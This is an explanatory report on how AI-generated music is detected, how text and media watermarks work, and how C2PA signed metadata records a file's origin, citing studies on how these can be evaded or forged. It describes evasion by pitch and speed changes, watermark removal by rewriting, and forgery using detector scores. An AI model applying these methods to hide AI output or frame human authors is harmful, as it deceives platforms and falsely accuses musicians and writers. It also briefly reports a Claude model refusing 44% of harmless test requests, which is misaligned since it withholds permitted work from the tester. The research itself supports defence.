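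A wrong label can do damage even when the song is available. Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, criticises Spotify's decision to exclude artists it classes as "AI Personas" from its recommendations by default, starting in mid-September 2026. Spotify accepts voluntary disclosures, but it also reviews profiles and applies the badge itself. If it badged a human musician by mistake, it could later remove the badge, but it could not give her the listeners she had missed, whereas YouTube can hand over missed advertising revenue.

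## Can detectors of AI-generated music withstand altered audio?

Few uploaders admit that a song is AI-made, so a platform that wants to label such songs usually needs a detector. The best published detectors are almost perfect on unaltered files. But uploaders can change a song's pitch or speed, as they already do to get past copyright matching. One well-known detection method missed more than nine in ten AI songs altered in these ways.

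### Why uploaders want to avoid an AI label

AI-generated music made up about 10% of daily uploads to the French streaming service Deezer in January 2025, when the company began counting it, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). By June 2026, it made up more than half on peak days. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts the current number of AI uploads at nearly 90,000 a day. The company had detected more than 42 million AI tracks by August 2026, according to its press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

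These songs account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. Fraudsters fake plays to collect royalties, and AI lets them make the songs cheaply. Deezer doesn't pay for streams it recognises as fraudulent.

Since 2025 Deezer has kept the AI songs it detects out of its recommendations. That penalty hardly matters to a fraudster whose listeners are bots, but in July 2026 Deezer announced it would also take down AI tracks used for fraud. Uploaders who want real listeners have more to lose from having their songs labeled as AI, and by the end of 2026 Deezer plans to let users hide AI music from their search results too.

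These figures cover only the AI songs that Deezer's detector caught, so a well-disguised one is counted as human-made. Deezer also sells the detector to other companies, which gives it a reason to stress the scale of the problem. Still, listeners would be a poor substitute for software. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had a fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Of the streaming users surveyed, 74% thought they had none.

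### What gives an AI-made song away

Many music generators first compose a song in a compressed code, then use a decoder to turn the code into sound. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) tried to detect the decoder and ignore the music.

If the human songs in a training set are mostly classical and the AI songs mostly rap, a detector can score well by learning to recognise classical music. To avoid this, the researchers compressed 25,000 human recordings and rebuilt each one in nine versions, using decoders like those in music generators. The rebuilt songs had the same notes and file quality as the originals, so the detector could learn only the traces left by the decoder. It classified 99.8% of test excerpts correctly. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a complete music generator.

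*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), which the same researchers later wrote with Kamil Akesbi, explains where some of these traces come from. A decoder stretches a fairly short sequence of numbers into tens of thousands of numbers per second of sound, using several upsampling layers. With a stride of 8, a common type of layer inserts seven zeros after each number, then smooths the result with a short filter.

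The numbers entering a layer usually have a nonzero average, so inserting zeros at regular intervals turns that steady level into a regular pulse. This pulse has energy at every multiple of its rate, which appears as small peaks in the spectrum of the finished song. The filter spans only a few numbers, so it can weaken the peaks but is unlikely to remove them all.

If numbers enter the layer at a rate of *f* per second and the stride is *k*, the peaks lie at 0, *f*, 2*f* and so on, up to half the new rate, *kf*/2. A stride of 8 gives five peaks. When a decoder has several layers, each one copies the peaks from the layer before, so the strides multiply. A widely used decoder called Encodec has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which multiply to 320. At 48,000 samples per second, the spacing is

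48,000 ÷ 320 = 150 Hz,

which puts 161 possible peaks between 0 and 24,000 Hz.

To check that the decoder's design alone determines these positions, the researchers trained one design four times. They used three music collections, training twice on one of them from different random starting points. The peaks varied slightly in height but stayed in the same places.

A very simple detector can exploit this. It averages the spectrum over the whole track, which blurs the changing notes together but preserves the fixed peaks. It then subtracts the smooth background and checks for peaks, typically between 5,000 and 16,000 Hz. In tests on the commercial generators Suno and Udio, it detected at least 99.9% of songs from two versions of Suno that weren't in its training data, but only 39.8% of songs from a version of Udio that wasn't in the data either, perhaps because Udio had changed its decoder.

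Deezer says the peaks that a music generator's decoder leaves in the audio are usually inaudible, so listeners wouldn't notice if an evader removed them. Disrupting a copyright fingerprint, by contrast, risks spoiling the song. A company could also redesign its decoder to leave fewer peaks simply because it wanted cleaner sound.

### How a change of pitch hides the traces

In the January 2025 study, Afchar and colleagues also shifted the pitch of their test songs up or down by as much as two semitones. The detector's catch rate for songs rebuilt with Encodec fell from at least 99.7% to about 1%. For songs rebuilt with another decoder, DAC, it caught between 1.7% and 3.1%. As with peak hashing in copyright matching, changing the pitch moves the peaks away from the positions the software checks. The researchers also made this comparison, noting that people on social networks already stretch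 songs or shift their pitch to get past fingerprinting and avoid copyright claims.

The detector's overall accuracy after the pitch change was 66.6%, but its accuracy on songs from Encodec was 1%, far worse than random guessing. The overall figure was higher because human music counted for half of it, and the detector still classified 99.4% of that music correctly. The detector also continued to recognise songs from two other types of decoder.

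This pattern suggests that the detector labels a song as human when it finds none of the traces it was trained to recognize. A "human" label is therefore weak evidence that a person made the song.

Careless handling of audio files can have the same effect. When the researchers took songs that Encodec had rebuilt at its highest quality and saved them in the common AAC format at a low quality setting, the detector caught only 0.8% of them. Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) fooled a commercial detector by converting audio to 22,050 samples per second, half the rate of a CD, which removes all sound above about 11,000 Hz. Somebody might do this just to make a file smaller.

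Further training on altered songs reliably restored the January detector's accuracy. The researchers gave this result little weight, because "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method". They expected detectors to need regular updates, like antivirus software.

Their training method also suggests a way to frame a human musician. They trained the detector using human recordings that had passed through a decoder as its examples of synthetic music. Someone could pass a rival's recording through a decoder and upload the result, and a detector of this kind would probably flag it. A musician might also do this to her own song by accident, using an audio tool that contains such a decoder. The flag would be correct in the sense that a neural network had produced the sound file, even though she had made the song herself.

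### Eleven detectors on the same songs

By October 2026, Liu, Meerza and colleagues had assembled a much larger collection for comparing detectors (*MUSEBENCH*, 2026). Its 361,166 tracks include human recordings, songs from ten generators, human songs remixed by AI, and altered copies of AI songs. They tested eleven detectors. They trained nine of them on part of the collection, including one that used the peak method Deezer's researchers had published, and paid to use the other two, which were commercial services.

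Researchers shifted the pitch of each AI song up or down by one or two semitones and made the song 10% faster or slower. The detector based on Deezer's published method missed 93.6% of the altered songs. AST, a neural network that examines spectrograms, missed 4.2%.

Their results on human music were very different. The researchers tested the nine detectors they had trained on 8,672 recordings from the Free Music Archive, all uploaded before 2010 and so too old to come from today's generators. The Deezer method correctly classified 94.4% of them as human, AST 79.8%, and M5, a small neural network that works directly on the sound wave, 75.8%. The other six scored below 60%.

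| Detector | AI songs missed, unaltered | AI songs missed after pitch and speed changes | Human songs wrongly flagged, familiar sources | Human songs wrongly flagged, unfamiliar source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published method | 2.8% | 93.6% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| AST | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| M5 | 1.4% | 26.2% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| ResNet18 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.0% | 71.6% |

ResNet18, another network that examines spectrograms, had the most alarming result. It made almost no mistakes on human music from the sources it had trained on, but it flagged nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar recordings as AI. The human recordings in its training set came from YouTube and the music site Jamendo, so it may have learned what files from those two sites have in common. Afchar and colleagues had designed their own training set to prevent this kind of shortcut.

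Liu and colleagues suggest that the Deezer method may also have a low rate of false alarms simply because it rarely flags anything. When they left one generator out of the training set and tested on its songs, the method missed 97.3% of songs from Google's Lyria RealTime and 96.6% from Riffusion, though only 1.7% from Suno. AST never missed more than 7.4% in these tests. An uploader could therefore escape the Deezer method without altering the audio, by choosing a generator that it wasn't trained on. Copyright matching has a similar gap when nobody has supplied a reference file.

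A platform that ran both detectors would have to decide what to do when they disagreed. If it flagged only the songs that both detectors flagged, it would miss at least 93.6% of the songs with altered pitch and speed. If it flagged every song that either detector flagged, it would flag at least 20.2% of unfamiliar human music. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. AST took about 4 milliseconds per excerpt on a powerful graphics processor, so checking one excerpt from each of 180,000 songs would take about 13 minutes.

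Saving AI songs as ordinary MP3 files raised AST's miss rate to 24.9%, while the Deezer method missed 12.3% of them. An evader who knew which detector a platform used could pick the audio change that worked best against it.

The researchers also tried a more sophisticated attack, adding tiny disturbances designed to fool M5 and another detector that works on the sound wave. Those two then missed around 90% of the songs, while the five networks that use spectrograms, including AST and ResNet18, missed between about 9% and 12%. This result is more encouraging than that of the attack on copyright matching, where disturbances designed to fool an imitation of Shazam's method also fooled Content ID. But an attacker who expected a spectrogram detector would probably design the disturbances to fool one.

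The 93.6% may not reflect how well Deezer's own service performs. In *AI-Music Detection* (2025), a note published with their code, Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues explain that the detector Deezer uses has several more layers, and that its results can differ significantly from those of the published method. The Suno songs in the benchmark also came from versions 2 to 3.5, which are now old. Liu and colleagues altered only AI songs, so their test can't show how often detectors would flag sped-up human songs, which matters because so many fans post them.

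AI-generated music is even harder to detect in the background of a video. In *AI-generated music detection in broadcast monitoring* (2026), Lopez-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues built a test set of 3,294 one-minute excerpts that imitate television sound, with short pieces of music partly hidden by speech. Existing detectors failed on it. Liu and colleagues likewise found that detectors generally did better with 30 seconds of music than with 10.

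### A detector that searches for shifted peaks

Some of Deezer's researchers and a group at École Centrale de Lyon have since tried to repair the peak method. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) starts with how a change of speed moves the peaks.

Suppose a decoder leaves peaks at 6,000 and 12,000 Hz. If somebody plays the song 5% faster, they move to 6,300 and 12,600 Hz. One has moved by 300 Hz and the other by 600, so the whole pattern has stretched. On a logarithmic scale, both move by the same distance, because

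log(1.05 × *f*) = log *f* + log 1.05.

The new detector divides each octave into 1,920 steps, so a 5% speed-up moves every peak by about 135 steps and leaves the shape of the pattern unchanged.

The detector learns one pattern of peaks for a generator. To check a song, it slides this pattern along the song's spectrum, measures how well the two match at each position, and bases its score on the best match. The position of the best match also shows how much somebody changed the speed. On songs from Suno v5, the detector's estimate of the speed was off by an average of 0.0004, where 1 is the original speed.

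The researchers measured success mainly with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged songs that really are AI-made, and recall is the share of AI-made songs that the detector flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does badly on either measure scores low. The table compares the old and new methods on 5,000 songs from Suno v5 and 5,000 human recordings. The altered versions ran at 0.7 to 1.4 times the original speed.

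| Songs used in training | Songs used in the test | F1, older method | F1, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Unaltered | Speed changed | 0.008 | 0.732 |
| Speed changed | Speed changed | 0.675 | 0.986 |
| Speed changed | Unaltered | 0.885 | 0.993 |

Retraining helped the older method with altered songs but made it worse on untouched ones. It had to learn a different set of peak positions for every speed, while the new method needs only one pattern. The second row is the best evidence that this is a real improvement, because the new method performed fairly well on speed changes that were not in its training data.

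### Good rankings and a badly placed threshold

The new detector did much worse when the researchers changed only the pitch. Its F1 score on Suno v5 fell to 0.279. Software usually changes pitch by stretching the song in time and then resampling it to its original length. The resampling moves the peaks, and the detector can search for them in their new positions. But the stretching also alters the peaks' strength, which the search can't correct.

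Almost all of the loss was in recall. Precision was still 0.987, so the formula gives

recall = (0.279 × 0.987) ÷ (2 × 0.987 − 0.279) ≈ 0.16.

The detector caught about 16% of the AI songs. Yet it still ranked songs well. If you picked one AI song and one human song at random, the AI song would have the higher score about 96% of the time. (Researchers call this measure AUC, and here it was 0.963.)

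A detector can score every AI song above every human song and still miss all the AI songs, because it flags a song only if its score passes a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, AI songs normally score about 0.9, and human songs score about 0.05. If a change of pitch lowers the AI songs' scores to 0.3, they still score higher than the human songs, but none passes the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch them all without flagging any human songs.

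Dugelay and colleagues suggest resetting the threshold in this way, or training the detector on pitch-shifted songs. On a real platform, though, the scores would overlap more than in this example. The platform also wouldn't know which songs somebody had shifted, so a lower threshold would apply to every upload, including human recordings that score 0.25. For Udio songs, the ranking itself was worse. The detector gave the human song the higher score in nearly one comparison in five, and changing the threshold can't correct that.

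An evader who learned that Deezer could detect speed changes would presumably try changing the pitch next. The researchers didn't test other common edits, such as equalisation and file compression, and they acknowledge that their method can't undo edits that shift different frequency bands by different amounts. The detector also has to learn each new generator's peaks from examples. Training takes less than five minutes on a consumer graphics card, so the harder part may be noticing a new generator and collecting enough of its songs.

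Another approach is to analyze the sung words, which listeners care about and an evader can't easily remove without changing the song. In *Double Entendre* (2025), Frohmann, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues combined an automatic transcript of the lyrics with features of the voice. Their detector worked better on altered audio than earlier detectors based on lyrics. This approach doesn't work on instrumental music, and it may also struggle when a person wrote the lyrics and an AI system generated the rest.

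### How many flagged songs would be human?

As in the earlier example of 1,000 songs, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI music is. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 songs and 10% are AI-made, roughly Deezer's share in January 2025. The platform's detector catches 90% of the AI songs and wrongly flags 5.6% of the human ones, as the published Deezer method did with unfamiliar music in MUSEBENCH.

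1,000 × 0.90 = 900 correct flags

9,000 × 0.056 = 504 wrong flags

More than a third of the flagged songs would be human-made. If half the uploads were AI-made, as on Deezer's recent peak days, the same detector would flag 4,500 songs correctly and 280 wrongly, so only about 6% of the flagged songs would be human-made. A distributor whose customers mostly record live should expect a larger share of its flags to be wrong.

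Evasion also makes flags less reliable, because it reduces the number of AI songs flagged but not the number of human songs. If half of the AI uploaders on the earlier platform, where 10% of songs are AI-made, changed the pitch and speed, the detector would catch only 6.4% of the altered songs at the rate in MUSEBENCH. It would flag 482 AI songs (450 unaltered and 32 altered) and 504 human songs, so just over half of its flags would fall on innocent people.

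Deezer reports much better results for the detector it uses. It says the detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI songs and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human ones. In the first example, that would mean about 998 correct flags and, on average, fewer than one wrong flag. Deezer doesn't give separate figures for altered songs. It also can't tell from its uploads how many disguised songs the detector misses, because it counts those as human. To find out, it would have to disguise songs of known origin and test the detector on them, as Liu and colleagues did.

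Deezer labels whole albums to reduce errors further, but how much that helps depends on how many tracks must be flagged before an album gets the label. If one were enough, and each human track had an independent 5.6% chance of being flagged by mistake, a ten-track human album would have a 44% chance of being labeled. Requiring most of the tracks to be flagged would make such mistakes very rare, but someone could then hide an AI song among human ones. Errors on the same album are probably not independent, though, since the tracks often share a studio and a producer.

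Dugelay and colleagues warn that a false accusation can irreparably harm a musician's income and reputation. They want platforms to have a human reviewer weigh a detector's score as one piece of evidence, rather than punish musicians automatically because of it. If 90,000 human-made songs arrived in a day, a false alarm rate of 5.6% would leave reviewers about 5,000 of them to clear, while Deezer's stated rate would leave fewer than nine. Reviewers couldn't settle many of these cases by listening. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people couldn't tell AI-generated songs from a human one, so a reviewer would need project files or other evidence of how the musician made the song.

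## Can a watermark survive someone who wants to remove or fake it?

AI-music detectors have to rely on traces that a generator leaves by accident, but a company that adds a watermark can choose how strong to make the signal and calculate how often human work would match it by chance.

Watermarks spread quickly in 2026 because on 2 August the EU's AI Act began requiring machine-readable marks on AI output. Google, which launched SynthID in August 2023, has used it to mark more than 100 billion pieces of content. OpenAI also uses SynthID for its images, as Simons notes in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models watermark text with a version of Google's published method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI and the French company Mistral have designed their own text watermarks.

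### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a way to watermark text. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the previous word to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then makes the green words somewhat more likely. The lists change at every step, so "river" might be green after "the" and red after "a". Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words.

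The detector turns that count into a score:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) ÷ √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of words in the text, γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list, and *g* is the number of green words the detector counts. Someone writing without the key will use about γ*T* green words by chance. The score is the number of standard deviations by which *g* exceeds γ*T*.

Suppose a text has 200 words and half the vocabulary is green for each word. A human author would use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the AI system's text has 140, its *z*-score is 40 ÷ 7.1, or 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text passes only about 3 times in 100,000. If somebody rewrites the text and 115 green words remain, the score falls to 2.1 and the detector finds no watermark.

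Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch the rewritten text, but it would also wrongly flag about 23,000 of every million human texts, compared with about 30 at a threshold of 4.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. In the rewritten text, 57.5% of the words are green. A 1,000-word text with the same proportion would score 4.7, which is still above the detection threshold. Rewriting that hides the origin of a product review may therefore fail to hide the origin of a long report.

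Changing one word can damage the mark in two places, because that word also determines the green list for the next one. If someone replaces 10% of the words at random, only about 81% (0.9²) of the words in the text are still original and follow an original word. In schemes that base each list on the four preceding words, the share falls to 59% (0.9⁵), and replacing a quarter of the words leaves only 24%. One reason to use several words anyway is that if each list depends on a single word, "Obama" may be green every time it follows "Barack", and a human article that repeats the name could pass the detection threshold.

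Predictable text is hard to watermark. In tests on 200-token passages written in the style of news articles, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of the watermarked texts before any editing. Most of the passages they missed left the model few plausible word choices, such as those it had reproduced from memory. Anthropic notes that computer code is often hard to watermark for the same reason.

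Newer schemes don't consistently favor any set of words. Li Xiang, first author of the paper on OpenAI's textGrain watermark, gave a simplified example in China Science Daily's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026). A model is equally likely to call today's weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible watermark keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the two words remain equally likely when averaged over all keys. Somebody with the right key can still check whether a text's word choices fit the pattern for that key, but editing still erases the evidence word by word.

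### Marks in pictures and sound

Pictures and recordings offer more places to hide a signal. Some watermarking systems slightly change the finished file, some train the generator to produce marked output, and others alter the generation process. Tree-Ring, for example, puts a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts, and its detector works backwards from the picture to estimate that noise.

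The detector then measures how closely the file matches a secret pattern, much as the text detector counts green words. It also has to check the right place in the file. Cropping a picture moves the pattern, and changing the pitch of a song moves a pattern in its spectrogram, just as it moves the peaks in a copyright fingerprint. This probably helps explain why an audio watermark failed under changes of pitch and speed in the 2026 comparison by Kazempourradi and colleagues. A person can make those changes with ordinary editing software, without the key or any knowledge of the watermark.

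A detector could search many pitches and speeds, but each extra attempt is another chance to flag human work by mistake. If one attempt has a false positive rate of one in a million, trying 1,000 combinations could raise the rate to about one in 1,000. The designer would then need a stronger mark or a stricter threshold.

In a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, the winning team removed about 96% of the image watermarks with little visible damage to the pictures. The contest did not test the version of SynthID in use today.

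### The impossibility argument

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that better design cannot fully solve the problem of watermark removal. It calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without seriously reducing the quality of the content, and weak if it only has to survive a stated set of changes. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the detector and its key stay secret.

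The first assumption is that the attacker, given a request and two answers, can tell whether the second answer is at least as good as the first. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and that a long enough series of them can turn the original answer into almost any other good answer.

A request for an essay on the French Revolution has a vast number of good answers, and a detector that rarely flags human work must leave nearly all of them unflagged. An attacker can make many small changes to a watermarked essay, keeping only those that preserve quality, until it no longer depends on the original. The detector is then about as likely to flag it as it is to flag human work, which in the earlier example is 3 times in 100,000.

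The attacker doesn't need to know the key, or even which watermarking method the company used. They also don't need a model as capable as the one that wrote the essay, because judging whether an essay is good is usually easier than writing a good one.

To test the argument, Zhang and colleagues attacked three text watermarks on output from Llama 2, a small open model. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-word method, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant of it, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the third. GPT-4 then compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to 1 (strongly prefers the altered text). Its average ratings were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals. But these ratings cover only texts from which the attack removed the mark, and GPT-4 may miss errors that a careful reader would notice.

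The theorem leaves open how much work removal takes. An attacker may have to make and check many changes, which is worthwhile for one valuable document but perhaps not for a thousand spam messages. A company can therefore still benefit from making removal slower and more expensive. Many attackers can also avoid that work by using a model that adds no watermark.

The theorem also guarantees only that the attack preserves the answer's quality, so the meaning may change. That doesn't matter to a student who just needs an essay that earns the same grade. Someone spreading a fake photograph of a particular politician at a particular meeting has less freedom, because many pictures of equal quality wouldn't show that scene. Similarly, the theorem applies poorly to copyright matching, because a pirate has to keep the song recognisable.

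Zhang and colleagues predicted that both assumptions would become easier to satisfy as AI improved. That has probably happened, since the models available to attackers are now much better at judging and revising text than those of 2023.

AI companies do not promise strong watermarks. According to Google's developer documentation, SynthID Text is not designed to directly stop motivated adversaries, although it can make misuse harder. Anthropic expects Claude's watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and doubts whether a text with every word replaced is still AI-generated. A student's essay arguably could be, because the student may have replaced the words but kept the AI system's research and argument.

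### How much editing do current text watermarks survive?

OpenAI published figures for its text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology. It caught about 80% of 200-token passages, as Rijo reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). In an editing test on 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and to 17% when 25% were replaced.

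Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, reports that the company's detector finds 91% to 95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is a stricter limit on false alarms. Comparing how the two companies' watermarks hold up against an adversary would require editing the same texts in the same way.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for several published methods. The team, mostly at Meta, generated 1,000 answers averaging 360 tokens with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and allowed false positives in one text per 1,000. They also tried to add fake watermarks to 1,000 human-written answers. Some attackers knew nothing about the watermark, others could get a yes-or-no result from a detector, and the best informed could see every token's score.

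The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Gumbel-max, like SynthID-Text, changes the source of randomness used to choose each word.

| Attack | Watermark | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Detector with full scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove by rewriting | Green-word | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Remove by rewriting | Gumbel-max | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Remove by changing 10% of words | Green-word | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
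| Remove by changing 10% of words | Gumbel-max | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forge by rewriting | Green-word | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forge by rewriting | Gumbel-max | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |

Rewriting removed most of the marks even when the attacker had no detector. It changed the meaning little by the researchers' measure, on which 0 means that software finds no difference between the original and the rewrite. Without a detector, it scored 0.054 on average across the watermarks they tested. With a yes-or-no detector, it scored 0.046, because the attacker could stop as soon as the mark was gone.

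When attackers couldn't see the detector's scores, changing a tenth of the words removed at most 10.7% of the marks in the table. The same amount of editing made OpenAI's detector miss about a third of the texts, even though its looser limit on false positives should have made detection easier. One possible reason is that OpenAI deliberately limits how far textGrain restricts the model's choice of words, which keeps answers varied but weakens the mark. The open model may also have chosen its words more freely than a commercial one does, leaving more room for a signal. Good results on a research model therefore may not hold for a product.

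### How a robust mark helps a forger

A forger, by contrast, wants a detector to find an AI company's watermark in work the company's model didn't produce. This is the closest counterpart to a false ownership claim in Content ID, since both make a working system assign content to the wrong source. It can hurt a human author accused of using AI, or an AI company blamed for text its model didn't write. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a watermark could help prove whether harmful content came from a particular model, but it can do this only if it is hard to forge.

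The easiest forgeries start from real AI output. Suppose a model writes a harmless 200-word text with 140 green words, and someone changes three words so that it defames a named person. Each change can affect two words in the count, so at least 134 green words remain. The score is still at least 4.8, well above the threshold, and the detector links the defamatory version to the AI company.

A watermark has to survive editing to be useful, but this also lets a forger change marked text and keep the mark. A mark that disappeared after any change would expose this forgery, but it would also disappear when an honest user corrected a typo. Designers can require more of the original text to survive, which stops more forgers but also makes it easier for others to remove the mark and evade detection.

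Faking a watermark on a text written entirely by a person is harder. In the table, forgers without a detector almost never succeeded by rewriting, but those who could see every token's score succeeded 78.6% of the time against the green-word method. Other researchers have learned to imitate watermarks without a detector by studying a large collection of marked output.

A watermark can mislead even when nobody has forged it. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a human author's essay carries Anthropic's watermark once Claude has translated it. Anthropic's detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A teacher would therefore be wrong to treat the watermark as proof of cheating, even when the detector has identified it correctly.

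A forged or misunderstood mark may also be harder to dispute than a false copyright claim, because the accused has only a statistical score to answer. The score may look overwhelming because a chance match is so unlikely. But that probability applies only if nobody tried to imitate the mark, and the accused would need to question that assumption.

### Who should be able to run the detector?

Gleichauf and Geer (2024) warned in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models* that an attacker with access to a detector could keep altering a text and testing it until the detector gave the result the attacker wanted.

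Milis and colleagues' figures suggest that this danger depends heavily on what the detector reveals. A yes-or-no answer raised the success of rewriting by 6 to 11 percentage points for the two watermarks in the table, but barely helped forgers. Full scores helped both kinds of attacker far more. A single overall probability is nearly as revealing as full scores, because an attacker can change one word and see how the number changes. A public website that displayed "87% likely to be AI" would therefore reveal much more to an attacker than one that answered only yes or no.

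Companies give the public less access to detectors for text than for other media. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026, points to public tools for checking its images and audio, but access to its text detector starts with researchers. Google's public check in Gemini accepts images, video and audio but not pasted text, according to the editing company Vappingo. The law may encourage this split, since California requires large providers to offer detection tools for images, video and audio but not for text, as the think tank CEPA points out. Milis and colleagues tested only text, so their reassuring result for yes-or-no answers doesn't show that the public image and audio tools are equally safe.

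Anthropic limits its text detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news organisations, researchers and educational bodies, and to some businesses that must check their own output (Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*). A university might therefore be able to test a student's essay when the student can't. Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early version of this kind of watermark in 2022 while working with OpenAI, said he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective tools for the public (Byrne, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, 2026).

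Without the key, an outsider may struggle even to confirm that a model adds a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried this on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. In the test, the model wrote out a number and then chose one of four fruits. Since the watermark depends on the preceding words, changing the number should shift the choice in a consistent way. None of the first ten versions of the test found a watermark.

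A redesigned test found a clear shift in Fable and very little in two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some numbers more than others, which broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance and made the planned result inconclusive. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift of about the same size. Stronger evidence came later, after Anthropic had watermarked the two comparison models and one of them developed the same shift without refusing any requests. Somebody with Anthropic's key could probably answer the same question by checking a few long texts.

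Wider access also reduces privacy if a company gives each customer a separate key. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested twelve watermarks with up to 16 accounts. Someone holding the detectors and the list of keys could trace at least 96% of outputs to the right account. An authority that received such access for one investigation could keep identifying the same people's anonymous writing afterwards. When every account in the experiments shared one key, outsiders who tried to identify accounts from their output did little better than guess. Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about users.

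Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the company uses two keys and publishes a detector for only one. In untouched output, the public and private marks should be about equally strong. A forger who relies on the public detector strengthens only the public mark, so the company can look for an imbalance between the two. Their strongest forgery method made almost every human text pass the watermark test, but the imbalance check caught most of these forgeries.

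The compromise helps the company more than the public, who see only the mark that a forger can manipulate. A reader would have to ask the company whether a positive result was real. The check also reveals little when someone changes a few words in real AI output without consulting the detector, because those changes affect both marks alike.

Cryptography could in principle let everyone check a mark that only the AI company can create. *DHMark* (2026), which proposes such a system, calls this public verifiability and distinguishes it from merely making the detector public. If the public detection rule also lets people create marked text, a positive result no longer proves where the text came from. Milis and colleagues found that existing cryptographic designs either work only if a stretch of text stays intact or cannot practically mark predictable text. For now, a watermark that anyone can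 check and nobody can forge is likely to be easy to break.

### Why time favours the attacker

A platform can rescan old uploads with better copyright fingerprints, but a better watermark can't help with files that already exist. A detector with better statistics can sometimes find a faint mark that an older one missed, but it can't recover a mark that editing has destroyed. Anthropic began marking text from some of its older models only in the autumn of 2026, so the text they produced before then will stay unmarked.

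An attacker who has a copy of a marked file can wait for better tools. An AI company can improve the watermark in its next model, but it can't recall and re-mark every copy of last year's output. A watermark that survives every known attack at release may therefore stop protecting a file while it is still in circulation.

A stolen key would let someone forge watermarks. Gleichauf and Geer warned that breaking a watermarking system would cast doubt on every mark its owner had already issued. They had secret algorithms in mind, whereas many current schemes publish the algorithm and keep only the key secret, so the company could replace the key and keep using the system. But anyone with the old key could still forge marks that appeared to date from before the theft. To trust an old mark, a checker would need separate evidence that the file had existed before the key leaked.

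## What can signed metadata prove once a file has been stripped or falsely signed?

A watermark can hold a short message at most, while signed metadata can hold a file's whole editing history. But the metadata is much easier to remove, because it is stored alongside the picture or sound rather than in it. The C2PA coalition's security guidance says the standard can protect a record from undetected tampering but not from complete removal.

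### From the shutter to the signature

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model and how the picture was made. One assertion contains the picture's cryptographic hash, which C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls a hard binding.

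The camera then lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with its private key. Each step depends on the one before:

hash of the picture → assertion

hash of each assertion → claim

claim + private key → signature

If a forger changes the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the assertion. If the forger corrects the assertion, the claim must be corrected too, and that breaks the signature. The forger can't make a new signature in the camera's name without using the camera's private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which the camera embeds in the image file.

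The manifest also includes a certificate, which links the key to a named signer. A program called a validator uses the certificate to verify the signature, then recomputes the hashes. It also checks whether the authority that issued the certificate is on a trust list, such as C2PA's, which names these authorities rather than every camera.

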